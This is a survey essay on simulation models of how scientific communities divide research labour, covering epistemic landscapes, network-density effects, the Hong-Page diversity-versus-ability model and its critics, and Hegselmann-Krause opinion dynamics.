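Zollman concluded from his first simulations that we should prefer communities of more isolated people when accuracy matters above all else. Rosenstock and colleagues think such models support a weaker conclusion. They call them "how-potentially" models, which draw attention to something that might happen in real communities without showing that it does. They think a result deserves further research if it survives changes to the model, or if we have good reason to think its conditions hold in the real world. They are less confident about the benefit of fewer links because it fails the first test and nobody knows whether it passes the second.

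The effect is absent from most of the settings that Rosenstock and colleagues tried, but that does not show it is rare in science, because real fields are not spread evenly over those settings. Research on a rare disease may well have a handful of teams, small trials and treatments that differ by only a point or two, the conditions under which the effect is strongest. Rosenstock and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say which settings real communities resemble.

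Researchers can also test a model by changing its assumptions, not just its numbers. In *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022), the links between agents change over time, as they do in real communities. The changing network reached a correct consensus less often than most of the fixed networks did. The simulated communities almost never agreed on the wrong answer, and the few that did were complete networks facing harder problems. So the changing network failed because its agents didn't reach agreement, and cutting more links would be unlikely to fix that.

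Zollman (2025) defends simulation on the grounds that experiments cannot answer some questions. Researchers could perhaps rearrange who talks to whom among ten people in a laboratory, but not among ten thousand, and they cannot ask people to stop being influenced by others. This is a good reason to build models, but it also means that nobody can check a model of a large community by experimenting on such a community.

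Wu and O'Connor add that scientists often cannot tell in advance which kind of model fits their problem. Suppose a new drug does worse than the old one, so doctors stop using it, as they should in a bandit problem. The drug might still have worked extremely well in combination with another therapy, but somebody would have had to keep studying it after it was clearly the worse choice on its own to find that out.

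Zollman claimed that a community needs transient diversity, however it comes about. Rosenstock and colleagues thought this claim was more robust than his others, because it held in all the models they discussed. Two years later, Borg and colleagues found an exception to it too. In their model of arguments, diversity went together with success under only one of the four standards for comparing theories.

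## Epistemic landscapes: simulated researchers searching for good approaches

Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) argue in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* that most scientific progress comes from people who work on the same topic in slightly different ways. Their example is research on artificial versions of the building blocks of DNA. One group of chemists reported such molecules in 2003, a second group put them into a strand of DNA, and a third used computers to study how stable such molecules are. All three groups could be right, and each group's results gave the next one something to work on. A lot of research is like this, whereas in a bandit model the options are rivals and a community succeeds when everyone settles on the better one.

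An epistemic landscape represents a research topic. Each point is an approach, which combines a research question, instruments, methods of analysis and background theories. Nearby points are similar approaches, and a point's height is the significance of the truths that the approach would uncover. Unlike agents in a bandit model, researchers learn exactly how valuable an approach is the first time they try it, but there are thousands of approaches, and nobody knows the value of those that no one has tried. It can also be good for researchers to end up with different approaches, so it matters how many of the valuable approaches they find, as well as whether anyone finds the best one.

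### Three ways to move

The landscape is a grid of 101 by 101 patches whose opposite edges join, and each of the 10,201 patches is an approach. Two smooth hills cover about a fifth of the grid, and the rest is flat ground with zero significance. Agents start at random places on the flat ground, facing in random directions, and every agent applies its rule once per cycle.

Agents called controls ignore everyone else. A control steps forward one patch and compares it with the patch she left. If the new patch is more significant, she takes another step forward. If the two are equal, she has a 2% chance of stepping in a random new direction and otherwise stays put until the next cycle. If the new patch is less significant, she goes back and turns to face a random direction.

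A follower looks at the eight patches around her and can tell which ones someone has visited, much as scientists can read one another's publications. If any visited patch is more significant than her own, she moves to the most significant one. If some have been visited but none is more significant than hers, she moves to an unvisited patch, or stops if there isn't one. If none has been visited, she picks one at random.

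Mavericks look at the same eight patches but prefer unvisited ones. If a maverick's patch is at least as significant as her previous one, she moves to a random unvisited neighbor. If all eight neighbors have been visited, she moves to a more significant neighbor, or stops if there is none. If her patch is less significant than her previous one, she goes back and turns to face a random direction.

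Weisberg and Muldoon ran each rule with communities of various sizes, from 10 agents up to 400 in some experiments. They usually repeated each setting 100 times when they measured how quickly agents found the peaks.

| Rule | Runs in which 10 agents found both peaks | Mean cycles needed when they did | Share of the hills that 400 agents visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 95% | 6,075 | 24% after 500 cycles |
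| Followers | 0% | – | 17% after 1,000 cycles |
| Mavericks | 99% | 80 | 90% after 200 cycles |

Even 200 followers found both peaks in only 12% of runs. Most of them never reached a hill.

The mavericks' own discoveries could account for all of the improvement that Weisberg and Muldoon found when they added mavericks to communities of followers. Adding 10 mavericks to 100 followers raised the share of the hills that the community visited from 7% to 15%, a gain of 8 percentage points. Adding 10 mavericks to 400 followers raised it from 17% to 28%, a gain of 11 points. Weisberg and Muldoon reasoned that the mavericks' own discoveries could not grow just because there were more followers, so the mavericks must also have helped followers get unstuck. But 10 mavericks working alone visited 12% of the hills in the same time, which is more than either gain.

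A community of only mavericks did best. Weisberg and Muldoon nevertheless recommended many followers and a few mavericks, because a scientist who avoids what others have done cannot borrow their techniques and equipment, and so needs more money and time. This reasoning is plausible, but research costs nothing in their model, so the simulations do not support it.

### A mistake in the code

Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found that very simple agents could do far better than the controls. Ten agents who wandered at random until they reached a hill, and then climbed it, found both peaks in 99% of runs. They took 249 steps on average, while the controls had taken about 24 times as long. Alexander and colleagues also found that two of the three rules in the original program did not work as the original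 article described.

The followers' program used "greater than or equal to" where it should have used "greater than". Suppose a follower starts alone on flat ground at patch A and steps to patch B. A is now the only visited patch next to her. Under the published rule, she would ignore A because it is no better than B, and move somewhere new. In the program, she went back to A because it was equally good. She then returned to B for the same reason, and kept moving between the two forever. Only followers who started right next to a hill had much chance of climbing it.

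The controls had a similar error, and the program also left out their first step forward. On flat ground, they stood still 98% of the time, whereas under the published rule they would have crossed it in a nearly straight line.

With the rules corrected, the controls, who pay no attention to their colleagues, did better on this landscape than researchers who copy or avoid their colleagues. They also found both peaks faster at every community size that Alexander and colleagues report. The mavericks did worse than in the original article, although the errors that Alexander and colleagues describe affected only the other two rules. With 10 agents, the mavericks found both peaks in 75% of runs, compared with 99% in the original.

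The benefit of mixing disappeared too. Alexander and colleagues separately counted the patches that each kind of agent visited. A community of 100 followers visited 23% of the hills on its own. With 50 mavericks present, the followers visited 21%, so the mavericks did not help them. The followers may even have hindered the mavericks. Fifty mavericks visited 19% of the hills alongside 100 followers, but only 12% alongside 400.

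Alexander and colleagues also invented a "swarm" rule, based on models of how fish and birds move in groups. Each agent has an inner and an outer zone around her. If somebody is ahead of her in the inner zone, she swerves away. Otherwise she turns toward the average direction of the agents in the outer zone. Then she takes a step forward. On a hill, she also has a 3% or 1.5% chance in each step, depending on the version, of an insight that turns her toward the peak. In a second version, the zone in which agents swerve is the larger one, so they only avoid one another and never match direction.

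| Rule (corrected) | Runs in which 10 agents found both peaks | Mean steps, 10 agents | Mean steps, 100 agents | Mean steps, 200 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 100% | 107 | 42 | 33 |
| Followers | 79% | 123 | 52 | 43 |
| Mavericks | 75% | 121 | 54 | 49 |
| Swarm that lines up | 100% | 167 | 64 | 45 |
| Swarm that only avoids | 100% | 151 | 41 | 32 |

In larger communities, the swarm that only avoids finds the peaks faster than the mavericks do. Its members all follow the same rule, so a community can search well without a mixture of strategies. But the controls are just as fast in large communities and much faster in small ones, so the table gives little reason to prefer the swarm. The swarms also visit more of the hills than the other agents do, but the comparison is unfair because the other agents stay at a peak once they reach it, while swarm agents keep moving.

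### When the parts of an approach depend on one another

The two smooth hills make searching easy, since a researcher who keeps moving uphill will get to the top. Searching may be harder in real research, where a new instrument and a new method of analysis might each be useless without the other. To represent this dependence, Alexander and colleagues used NK landscapes, which biologists had developed to study how genes work together.

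On an NK landscape, an approach has *N* parts, and each part comes in two versions. The approach's score is the average of its parts' contributions, and each part's contribution depends on its own version and on the versions of *K* other parts. If *K* is 0, each part can be improved separately and the landscape has a single peak. As *K* rises, the landscape becomes more rugged, with more peaks below the highest one. When every part depends on all the others, knowing one approach's score doesn't help predict the scores of similar ones.

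Suppose there are just two parts, an instrument and a method of analysis. If *K* is 0, an old instrument might contribute 0.4 and a new one 0.8, while an old method contributes 0.6 and a new one 1.0. If *K* is 1, the contribution of each part depends on the other part as well, as in these made-up numbers:

| Instrument | Method | Score if *K* = 0 | Instrument's contribution if *K* = 1 | Method's contribution if *K* = 1 | Score if *K* = 1 |
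|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| New | Old | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Old | New | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| New | New | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

When *K* is 0, any researcher who updates one part at a time reaches the best approach. When *K* is 1, a researcher with an old instrument and an old method is stuck at 0.6, because changing either part alone makes things worse.

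Copying can also go wrong. Suppose a colleague who already uses the new method buys the new instrument, and her score rises from 0.3 to 0.9. If the researcher at 0.6 hears of this and buys the same instrument, her own score falls to 0.2. Copying the colleague's whole approach would have raised it to 0.9.

The simulated researchers in Alexander and colleagues' version change one randomly chosen part at a time and keep the change if their score improves. With social learning, everyone also adopts any change that improved somebody else's score. When the contributions were random, social learning made little difference. With 24 parts that each depended on eight others, for example, the average final score was 0.68 without social learning and 0.70 with it. When the contributions followed a regular pattern, social learning made the search much shorter. With 96 parts that each depended on four others,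 it cut the average number of steps from 998 to 278.

The simulations show that the value of learning from others depends on the shape of the landscape, which researchers cannot see in advance. The simulations do not show that such learning is harmful on rugged landscapes, though Alexander and colleagues warn that it may be.

### Explorers and extractors

Followers are a strange model of cautious scientists because they go to patches that others have already visited, where, in the model, nothing is left to discover. Thoma (2013) argues in *Explorers, Extractors, and the Benefits of Diversity in Science* that even unadventurous scientists try to do something new. In her model everyone avoids duplication, but explorers prefer to work far from others and extractors close to them.

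If nobody else has visited the patches around an explorer, she keeps going forward until the ground starts to fall, then goes back and turns in a random direction. If others have visited some of those patches, she moves to the unvisited patch farthest from theirs. An extractor moves to the unvisited patch closest to the best one that someone else has visited nearby, or to a random unvisited patch if nobody else has visited any nearby. Both pick a nearby patch at random if none are unvisited.

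Thoma used the same kind of grid with two hills and tried groups of 40 with different proportions of explorers, running each mixture 50 times. She measured how much of the landscape's total significance the group discovered, so a patch near a peak counts for more than one at the foot of a hill. The results depended on how far agents could see and move in one round. After 150 rounds, the groups had discovered these shares:

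| How far agents can see and move | Extractors only | Mixed group | Explorers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eight neighboring patches | 30% | 60% (half explorers) | 67% |
| Up to 10 patches away | 85% | 93% (40% explorers) | 58% |

When agents can only see and move to neighboring patches, explorers leave long trails of visited ground that extractors cannot cross, so many extractors get trapped on worthless ground. With a range of three patches or more, extractors can jump over the trails, and the best mixture did better than explorers alone or extractors alone at every point that Thoma checked. Explorers find the high ground, and extractors stay to work through it while the explorers go elsewhere. She cautions against reading much into the exact proportions, because neighboring mixtures often performed almost equally well.

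A longer range can reduce how much the community discovers. When agents could see and move across the whole landscape, even the best mixture had discovered only 79% of the significance after 300 rounds, compared with practically all of it at a range of 10. The extractors all crowded around the highest patch that anyone had found and abandoned the other hill. Sharing information widely can therefore do harm even when no results are misleading, because everyone correctly learns which approach is best so far and wants to work near it.

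Thoma thinks the middle range is the most realistic. If one round is a month of research, scientists who could see only neighboring patches would be unaware of work they could be doing themselves two months later. The fences are also probably a side effect of the flat map, since an approach that can vary in many ways offers more routes around a trail.

The useful mixture would not last, however, if scientists cared only about making significant discoveries. In the mixed groups with a range of 10, extractors discovered more significance per move than explorers did, so such scientists would prefer to be extractors. Thoma suggests that extra prestige and grants for novel work may solve this problem, much as the priority rule in Strevens's model can draw people to less popular programs.

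### Slow exploration and rough ground

Mavericks have an unfair advantage if exploring new ground takes no extra time or effort. In 2017 Samuli Pöyhönen made agents wait 10 time steps whenever they entered a patch that no one had visited. He also judged a community by its members' average height on the landscape instead of by how much ground they had covered. An equal mixture of followers and mavericks then reached high ground faster than mavericks alone. Weisberg and Muldoon had this kind of drawback in mind when they recommended a mixture, although Pöyhönen's followers used the corrected rule.

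Pöyhönen also objected to the two usual measures of a community's success, which are reaching the peak and covering a lot of ground. A community can reach the peak by having every scientist quickly move to the single best approach, which leaves no division of labor, and the ground it covers may be nearly worthless. In his own model, 50 agents collect significance from the patches they stand on, gradually using them up. A single agent needs roughly 500 time steps to get nearly everything out of one patch. The community's score is the total significance it collects, so agents need to find good approaches without all staying on the same ones.

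Each agent can see how well all the others are doing. She heads for a colleague's approach if the average gain in height per step is above her personal threshold. Otherwise she searches for higher ground nearby. Suppose a colleague is on a peak 1,000 units high and the agent is on flat ground. With a threshold of 100, she sets out only if the peak is less than 10 steps away. With a threshold of 1, she sets out from anywhere on the map.

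On smooth hills, independent agents with high thresholds did slightly better than agents who readily followed others. The independent agents spread over both hills, while the followers gathered on one, used it up, and then had to search for the second.

Pöyhönen then scattered small bumps over the landscape to represent dead ends, which are approaches that no small change can improve even though much better ones exist. Independent agents got stuck on the bumps. Agents who followed others did much better because they would cross low ground to reach a successful colleague, but they still tended to gather on one hill and neglect the other. The best communities had 10% to 20% independent agents. When the majority had exhausted the first hill, an independent agent was often still working on the neglected one and could lead them there. With more than 20%, too many agents were stuck on bumps.

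This result holds only if the landscape is rough enough to trap independent agents and its hills contain more work than a few agents can do. When agents could use up a patch much faster, independent agents alone could do better than agents who followed others, even on a rough landscape. A field would therefore have to know quite a lot about its problems before it could use the 10% to 20% figure.

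### Hidden peaks and network density

The agents in these models differ in how they respond to other people's work, but Patrick Grim gave every agent the same rule and varied who could see whose results. *Modeling Epistemology* (Grim 2019) describes simulations in which 50 agents start with random hypotheses, represented as points along a line. Each agent compares her result with those of her contacts. If a contact's result is better, she moves about halfway toward that contact's hypothesis, with a small random error.

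When the landscape was smooth, agents in all the networks found the highest point. Grim then used a landscape where the highest point was a narrow, hard-to-find spike, and the agents' success varied greatly between networks.

| Network | Runs in which the agents found the hidden peak |
|---|---|
| Ring, each agent sees one neighbor on either side | 66% |
| Ring with a few links moved at random | 55% |
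| Ring, each agent sees two neighbors on either side | 50% |
| Random links, with a 10% chance of a link between any two agents | 47% |
| Wheel | 42% |
| Hub | 37% |
| Complete network | Lowest of all |

In a complete network, everyone moves toward the same point at once and skips large areas in between, where the spike may be. In a ring, different groups of neighbors move toward different points, so together they search more of the line.

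In later simulations, described in *Scientific Networks on Data Landscapes*, Grim, Singer and colleagues measured a landscape's difficulty with a "fiendishness index". The index is higher when someone who starts at a random place and always moves uphill is less likely to reach the highest point. According to Grim's summary, rings again found the highest point most often and complete networks least often, while the order for speed was roughly the reverse.

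This resembles the Zollman effect, but it doesn't depend on unlucky results. Every result in Grim's simulations is accurate, and links do harm because they bring everyone to the same part of the landscape. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* reports a similar pattern on NK landscapes, where dense networks solved simple problems best and sparse networks did better on complex ones.

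### Copying the best approach, or just a better one

Researchers might be able to keep all their links if they responded differently to what they see. *Better than Best* (Wu 2023) compares two ways of copying on NK landscapes. Some agents always copy the best approach among their contacts, while others copy a randomly chosen contact who is doing better than they are. Unlike the agents in the instrument example, they copy the whole approach.

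Suppose a researcher's approach scores 0.5 and her three contacts' approaches score 0.55, 0.6 and 0.7. If she copies the best one, she moves to 0.7. If she copies one of the three at random, she moves to about 0.62 on average. Copying at random lowers her expected score this round by about 0.08, but it may preserve an approach that everyone else would have dropped, and a small change to that approach might raise its score to 0.9.

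Each simulated community had 100 agents, and each approach had 20 parts, which allowed over a million possible approaches. Agents copied others every one to five rounds and otherwise tried changing one part of their own approach. An agent already ahead of all her contacts tried a change instead of copying. Wu ran each setting 1,000 times. Communities that copied the best approach did better at first and usually agreed sooner, but those that copied any better approach generally ended with higher scores.

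The difference was larger in densely connected communities, because more links made the agents who copied the best approach do worse in the end, while the others kept doing well. This suggests a way to get some of the benefit of a sparse network without hiding anyone's results.

The advantage held in every setting where agents copied others less than once per round. It was less reliable when they copied in every round, because the community could then agree on one approach before agents working on the others had time to improve them.

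In a mixed community, the agents who always copied the best approach scored high early on and later benefited from the others' discoveries. The mixed community did better than one in which everyone copied the best approach, but worse than one in which everyone copied any approach better than their own. So Wu's results support a mixture of approaches but not a mixture of strategies. As with Thoma's explorers, the most useful members of the community have a reason to stop doing what makes them useful. Wu suggests funding exploratory work and relying on scientists who enjoy trying unusual ideas.

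### When nobody knows which approach is best

In the models so far, all agents know exactly how good an approach is once someone has tried it. Alexander and colleagues point out that mistakes would be a particular problem for mavericks. If the first visitor wrongly reports that a peak is worthless, mavericks will avoid it, possibly for a very long time.

In *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, Louis and Dubova (2026) studied what happens when researchers copy approaches that only seem successful. Their simulated world has between three and eight variables, with regular patterns in some regions and random noise everywhere else. Each scientist's theory is a small neural network that she fits to the results of her experiments. Scientists share data and sometimes copy parts of one another's networks. They judge a theory by how well it fits the data collected so far. Louis and Dubova can also check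 how well it describes the simulated world itself.

In 2,301 simulations with randomly chosen settings, the simulated scientists usually overestimated their theories, and did so more as the number of variables grew. A stronger preference for copying theories that seemed successful improved the worst quarter of theories but made the best quarter worse, with very little effect on the average. The median error of the best theories was 87.5 in communities with a strong preference, compared with 67.7 in communities without one. Copying apparent success therefore makes sense when the main aim is to avoid terrible theories, but not when a field needs a few excellent ones.

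In another experiment, a search program adjusted the communities' habits to make their theories seem as successful as possible. The communities it settled on ranked at the 81st percentile for apparent success, but only at the 32nd for real success. Copying is one reason for this gap. Another is that the program could also choose how complex the theories were, and it always ended up with the most complex ones, which are good at fitting random noise.

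The simulated scientists also judge their theories on the same data they used to build them, which makes almost any theory look better than it is. Real scientists can test a theory on new data before they copy it. All the scientists in a given simulation have the same copying habits, so the results do not show whether a few who ignored apparent success could have protected the rest.

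## Hong and Page's model: varied problem solvers against the best performers

Suppose an organization with a hard problem tests 1,000 capable applicants and can hire 20. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, describe conditions under which 20 applicants chosen at random do better than 20 of the top scorers. They sum this up as "diversity trumps ability". They mean functional diversity, which is variety in how people represent a problem and search for solutions. Variety of race, gender or age matters in their model only if it brings such differences with it.

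Hong and Page's problem solvers cooperate fully and differ only in where they look for improvements, whereas the agents in Weisberg and Muldoon's simulations, and in Thoma's, differ in how they respond to each other's work.

### How a group searches the ring

The possible solutions are 2,000 points on a ring, each with a random value between 0 and 100. A solver has three different step sizes between 1 and 12, in a fixed order. It cycles through its steps in order, moving ahead by each one if the point it would reach has a higher value, and stops when all three fail from the same point. Because order matters, there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible solvers. A solver's score is the average value at which it stops, over all 2,000 starting points.

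In a group, the first member searches until she is stuck, the second starts from there, and they keep taking turns until nobody can improve on the result. The group can therefore get stuck only at a point where every member is stuck.

This example uses a ring of 20 points with made-up values. Ann has the steps (1, 2, 5), Bea has (3, 4, 6), and they start at point 1, which is worth 40.

| Solver | Starts at | Points she checks, with their values | Stops at |
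|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 (40) | 2 (35), **3 (62)**, 8 (30), 4 (20), 5 (33) | 3 (62) |
| Bea | 3 (62) | **6 (71)**, 10 (45), 12 (68), 9 (58) | 6 (71) |
| Ann | 6 (71) | 7 (38), 8 (30), **11 (90)**, 12 (68), 13 (25), 16 (74) | 11 (90) |
| Bea | 11 (90) | 14 (12), 15 (83), 17 (9) | 11 (90) |

Bold type marks the moves. Ann alone would have stopped at a value of 62. Bea alone would never have left point 1, because points 4, 5 and 7 are all worth less. Together they reach 90, though they miss point 18, which is worth 97 and lies seven positions ahead. In *Making the Difference*, Page calls this superadditivity, meaning that a combination of tools can achieve more than the tools do separately. A partner with the steps (5, 2, 1) would not have helped Ann, because that partner gets stuck at the same points as she does.

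### The best ten against a random ten

Hong and Page ranked all the solvers on a ring by their individual scores, then compared a group of the best with a group of the same size drawn at random. In a typical run, the best solver scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3. The ten best averaged 87.1 individually and ten random solvers averaged 85.6, but as groups the best reached 93.2 and the random ones 94.7. Averages over 50 trials were similar:

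| Group size | Longest possible step | Best solvers | Random solvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 | 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 | 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

The result is easy to reproduce. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) ran groups of nine on 1,000 random rings, and the random group beat the group of best performers on 97.6% of them.

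The best solvers lose because they are nearly copies of one another. Grim and colleagues list the nine best solvers on each of ten rings. On one ring, all nine have both 4 and 12 among their steps. Between them, the nine use only four to seven of the 12 step sizes, depending on the ring, whereas nine random solvers can expect to use about 11. A group that has five step sizes gets stuck at any point that is higher than five particular others, and such points have an average value of about 86. With 11 step sizes, a point has to be higher than 11 others to stop the group, and the average value of those points is about 92. (The groups' actual scores are higher than this because a high stopping point tends to catch more searches.)

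Doubling both groups from ten to 20 members halves the random group's lead. The top 20 are more varied than the top ten, while the random ten already had most of the step sizes.

### What the theorem proves

Hong and Page also offer a theorem to explain the simulation. It assumes a finite pool of different solvers, from which one can draw any number of copies, and it has these conditions:

- No solver ever ends at a worse solution than the one she started from.
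- No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- Wherever one solver is stuck short of the best solution, some other solver in the pool can improve on it.
- One solver has a higher average score than all the others.
- A group gets stuck only where all its members are stuck.

The theorem then guarantees, with probability one, that for some group size, a random draw from the pool beats the same number of top performers from some larger draw.

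The mathematician Abigail Thompson thinks the theorem has almost no content. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), she illustrates the proof with a pool of six solvers and a die. Fifty throws of the die select the solvers for group A, which will include all six more than 99.9% of the time. Another 10,000 throws select a much larger set of solvers, and the best 50 of those form group B. The best solver will have come up far more than 50 times, so group B consists of 50 copies of her. Extra copies add nothing, so the theorem compares the whole pool with one of its members. By assumption, the whole pool always finds the best solution and the single member sometimes doesn't.

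Thompson concludes that the theorem has no bearing on hiring, since nobody hires 50 people from a pool of six. Hong and Page admit that the top performers are identical only because the published version is simple, and they write that in a more general version the top performers are merely similar. That answers the complaint about clones, but the theorem still assumes that the random group is large enough to get past every obstacle, which is most of what it sets out to show.

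Thompson also found a mistake in the theorem. Hong and Page's formal condition requires only that some solver would move from each inferior solution, but that solver might move to another solution of equal value. A pool can therefore satisfy the condition and still get stuck at an inferior solution. Ruling out ties repairs the theorem, and according to Grim and colleagues, Page had already added a sufficient assumption in a 2007 book. In the same book, he wrote that the claim is true "just as 1 + 1 = 2 is true". This is right about the corrected theorem, but not about the hiring advice he drew from it.

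Thompson's most damaging point is that the theorem does not describe the simulation. If the second-highest point on the ring is more than 20 steps behind the highest, no solver can get from it to the highest, and the third condition fails. With 2,000 points, the chance that it is within 20 steps is about 1%. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) defends her against Page's published reply. Grim and colleagues don't rely on the theorem. They treat the simulation as the real evidence, and it shows random groups beating groups of the best performers under much weaker conditions than the theorem requires.

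Hong and Page's model still supports a modest conclusion. Mayo-Wilson takes them to have shown that "choose the best individuals" is not a conceptual truth about teams in general. A relay team should consist of the fastest runners because each runner's time adds to the total, but the rule fails in the ring because a second solver who resembles the first adds almost nothing.

### Diversity or randomness?

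Thompson also reproduced the simulation but disputes what it shows. Hong and Page measure the diversity of two solvers by comparing their steps position by position. Thompson built groups of ten with the highest possible diversity on this measure, and all of them did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She concluded that the benefit comes from randomness, which computer scientists have long known can improve a search. She adds that the measure could just as well be called "hostility" and used to advise firms to hire people who dislike one another.

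Grim and colleagues reply that the measure of diversity is flawed. By Hong and Page's definition, the solvers (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) are maximally diverse because they differ in every position, yet they check the same three points and get stuck in the same places. In Thompson's runs, where steps went up to 20, ten solvers can have the maximum diversity while using only ten of the 20 step sizes between them. Ten random solvers use about 16 on average. When Grim and colleagues instead chose groups to cover as many step sizes as possible, those groups clearly beat the random ones. In a separate 2019 paper, Daniel Singer, one of the group, argued on similar grounds that diversity, not randomness, trumps ability.

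This reply seems right. A random draw is an easy way to get a wide range of methods, but a deliberate choice does better. The reply also means that recruiting different people improves a field's search only if their differences let them find improvements that the others would miss.

### When skill carries over

Many readers took the result as a case against experts. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, for example, cited it as showing that diverse groups of nonexperts solve many problems better than experts do. Grim and colleagues object that the top scorers on a random ring are not experts. Expertise should carry over to similar problems, so someone who is good at judging the fuel efficiency of this year's cars should also be good at judging next year's. All nine of the best solvers on one ring had steps 4 and 12, but none of the best solvers on the next two rings had either, so the top scorers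 were just the solvers whose steps happened to suit one set of random numbers.

Grim and colleagues smoothed the ring so that expertise could matter. They assigned random values only to points some distance apart and joined them with straight slopes, so neighboring solutions had similar values. The smoothing factor is the average distance between the assigned points. On smooth rings, a solver who did well on one ring tended to do well on others. Nearly all the best solvers had a step of 1, which lets them climb any slope to the top. At higher smoothing factors, nearly all also had a step of 12, which can carry them across a valley.

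With steps of up to 12, the random groups lost their lead at a smoothing factor of about 4. Above that, the best solvers won by a small margin. At a smoothing factor of 6, they scored 0.760 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.756 for the random groups.

Other changes to the model restored the advantage of diversity. At a smoothing factor of 8, random groups won again when solvers could take steps of up to 24. As a rough rule, they win when the longest possible step is at least three times the smoothing factor. Diversity also helped more when group members searched simultaneously from the same point and all moved to the best point anyone found. Increasing the group size shifted the advantage from the best solvers to random ones. In many settings, groups that mixed the best solvers with random ones beat groups of either kind alone.

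So transferable skill weakens the case for diversity but doesn't always defeat it, because a second expert with the same useful methods as the first is still partly redundant. At a smoothing factor of 1, nearly every top solver had the useful step of 1, yet the random groups did better than the groups of top solvers.

In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) replicated two of Hong and Page's models and found both inadequate for showing whether, or when, diversity beats ability. The ring model leaves little room for differences in ability. Every solver has exactly three steps, and in the typical run only three points out of 100 separated the best from the worst. A real field may contain people who cannot follow the problem at all, and replacing an expert with one of them would lose far more than the 1.5 points by which the top ten outscored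 the random ten as individuals. Hong and Page's applicants were all capable, a condition that people easily forget when they quote the slogan.

### Recognizing an improvement

The problem solvers all agree that 71 is higher than 62, so when Bea finds point 6, Ann accepts it at once and starts from there. If Ann could not see that it was better, or did not believe it, the pair would have stayed at 62 and Bea's different steps would not have helped.

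Suppose instead that each member searches alone and that the group, unable to tell good answers from bad, adopts one member's answer at random. In the typical run, the group's expected score would then be the average of its members' scores, which is 87.1 for the ten best and 85.6 for the random ten. The best solvers would win by 1.5 points, the same margin by which they lose when the group can pass along every improvement.

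*Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* points out that models of collective problem solving usually assume that scientists with the same evidence agree on how good each approach is, but real scientists may disagree. Hong and Page saw a related difficulty, which is that people who represent a problem in very different ways may not understand one another's solutions. They suggest that firms might therefore want employees who see problems alike but search for solutions differently.

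Barrett (2025) defends the model in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?* He accepts that the theorem doesn't literally apply to realistic cases, but argues that its "baton-passing" mechanism does. He thinks the mechanism can work even in bargaining between people with different values, though that would still require each party to recognize a proposal as better by its own standards.

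A field experiment fits a moderate view of the value of diversity. In *The Grammar of Diverse Knowledge Combination in Teams*, Boudreau (2024) randomly assigned 872 adults from fields such as law, engineering and design to 218 teams of four for a three-week innovation sprint. Teams with an intermediate diversity of knowledge produced the highest-quality innovations. Among innovations of similar quality, novelty kept rising with diversity.

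Forecasting is a different task, because nobody can check a forecast when a colleague proposes it. The University of Michigan's *Diversity only marginally boosts accuracy of group's predictions* describes a study in which Stephanie de Oliveira Chen and Richard Nisbett found that small crowds could be wiser than individuals at predictions and estimates, but that the crowd's demographic diversity mattered far less. The study does not count against Hong and Page, because they make no claim about demographic variety as such, and people from similar backgrounds can still think very differently.

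Someone choosing a panel should therefore first ask whether its members could recognize a better answer if one of them proposed it. Engineers can test a design and mathematicians can check a proof, so their panels can gain a lot from members with different methods. If the problems also resemble earlier ones, a good record on those is evidence of real skill and should count for more in the choice. A panel estimating the risk from advanced AI can't check its answers as well or rely as much on its members' past records.

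## Models of specialists who see different evidence

People who rely on a specialist often cannot check her answer and have never seen her evidence. Most of the models discussed so far leave this problem out. Zollman's scientists can all run the same trials, and Hong and Page's problem solvers all agree on which of two solutions is better. In other models, members of a community differ in what they can observe or in their reasons for trusting one another. Researchers use these models to study whether the observations of a few members can correct everyone else.

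### When only some people investigate

Hegselmann and Krause (2006), in *Truth and Cognitive Division of Labour*, studied communities in which everyone exchanges opinions but only some people investigate. An opinion is a number between 0 and 1, such as an estimate of some quantity. In each round, everyone averages her own opinion with all the others that lie within a distance ε of it, and ignores the rest. Investigators also receive a signal that draws them toward the true value, h. In the notation of Kurz and Rambau (2014), in *On the Hegselmann-Krause conjecture in opinion dynamics*, and with equal weight on every opinion within range, person i's next opinion is

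x_i(t + 1) = α_i·h + (1 − α_i) × (the average of all x_j(t) with |x_i(t) − x_j(t)| ≤ ε).

Here α_i is the weight that person i gives to the signal, which is 0 for anyone who does not investigate.

Suppose the truth is 0.7 and ε is 0.2. Ida investigates with a weight of 0.3 and starts at 0.5. Jon and Kim do not investigate, and start at 0.4 and 0.2. Ida listens to Jon but not to Kim, whose opinion is more than ε from hers, so she averages her own opinion with Jon's to get 0.45. She moves to 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.45 = 0.525. Jon listens to both of the others and moves to 0.367, farther from the truth than he started. Kim listens only to Jon and moves to 0.3. By the third round all three listen to one another, and from then on their average opinion moves a tenth of the remaining distance to the truth each round.

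If Ida had given the signal a weight of 0.8, she would have moved to 0.65 in the first round, out of range of Jon at 0.367. She would have gone on to the truth alone, while Jon and Kim settled at 0.333. This happens at any weight above about 0.47. An investigator who follows her evidence closely can therefore help her community less than one who follows it more slowly, because the others stop listening to her before they have had time to move.

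Hegselmann and Krause proved that if everyone has at least a slight inclination toward the truth, the whole community reaches it under rather weak conditions, and that a single investigator can sometimes lead everyone there. Kurz and Rambau later confirmed Hegselmann and Krause's conjecture that investigators always reach the truth eventually, whatever the others believe. The others may never reach it. If Kim had started at 0.1, for example, she would have been out of Jon's range as well as Ida's and stayed at 0.1 forever.

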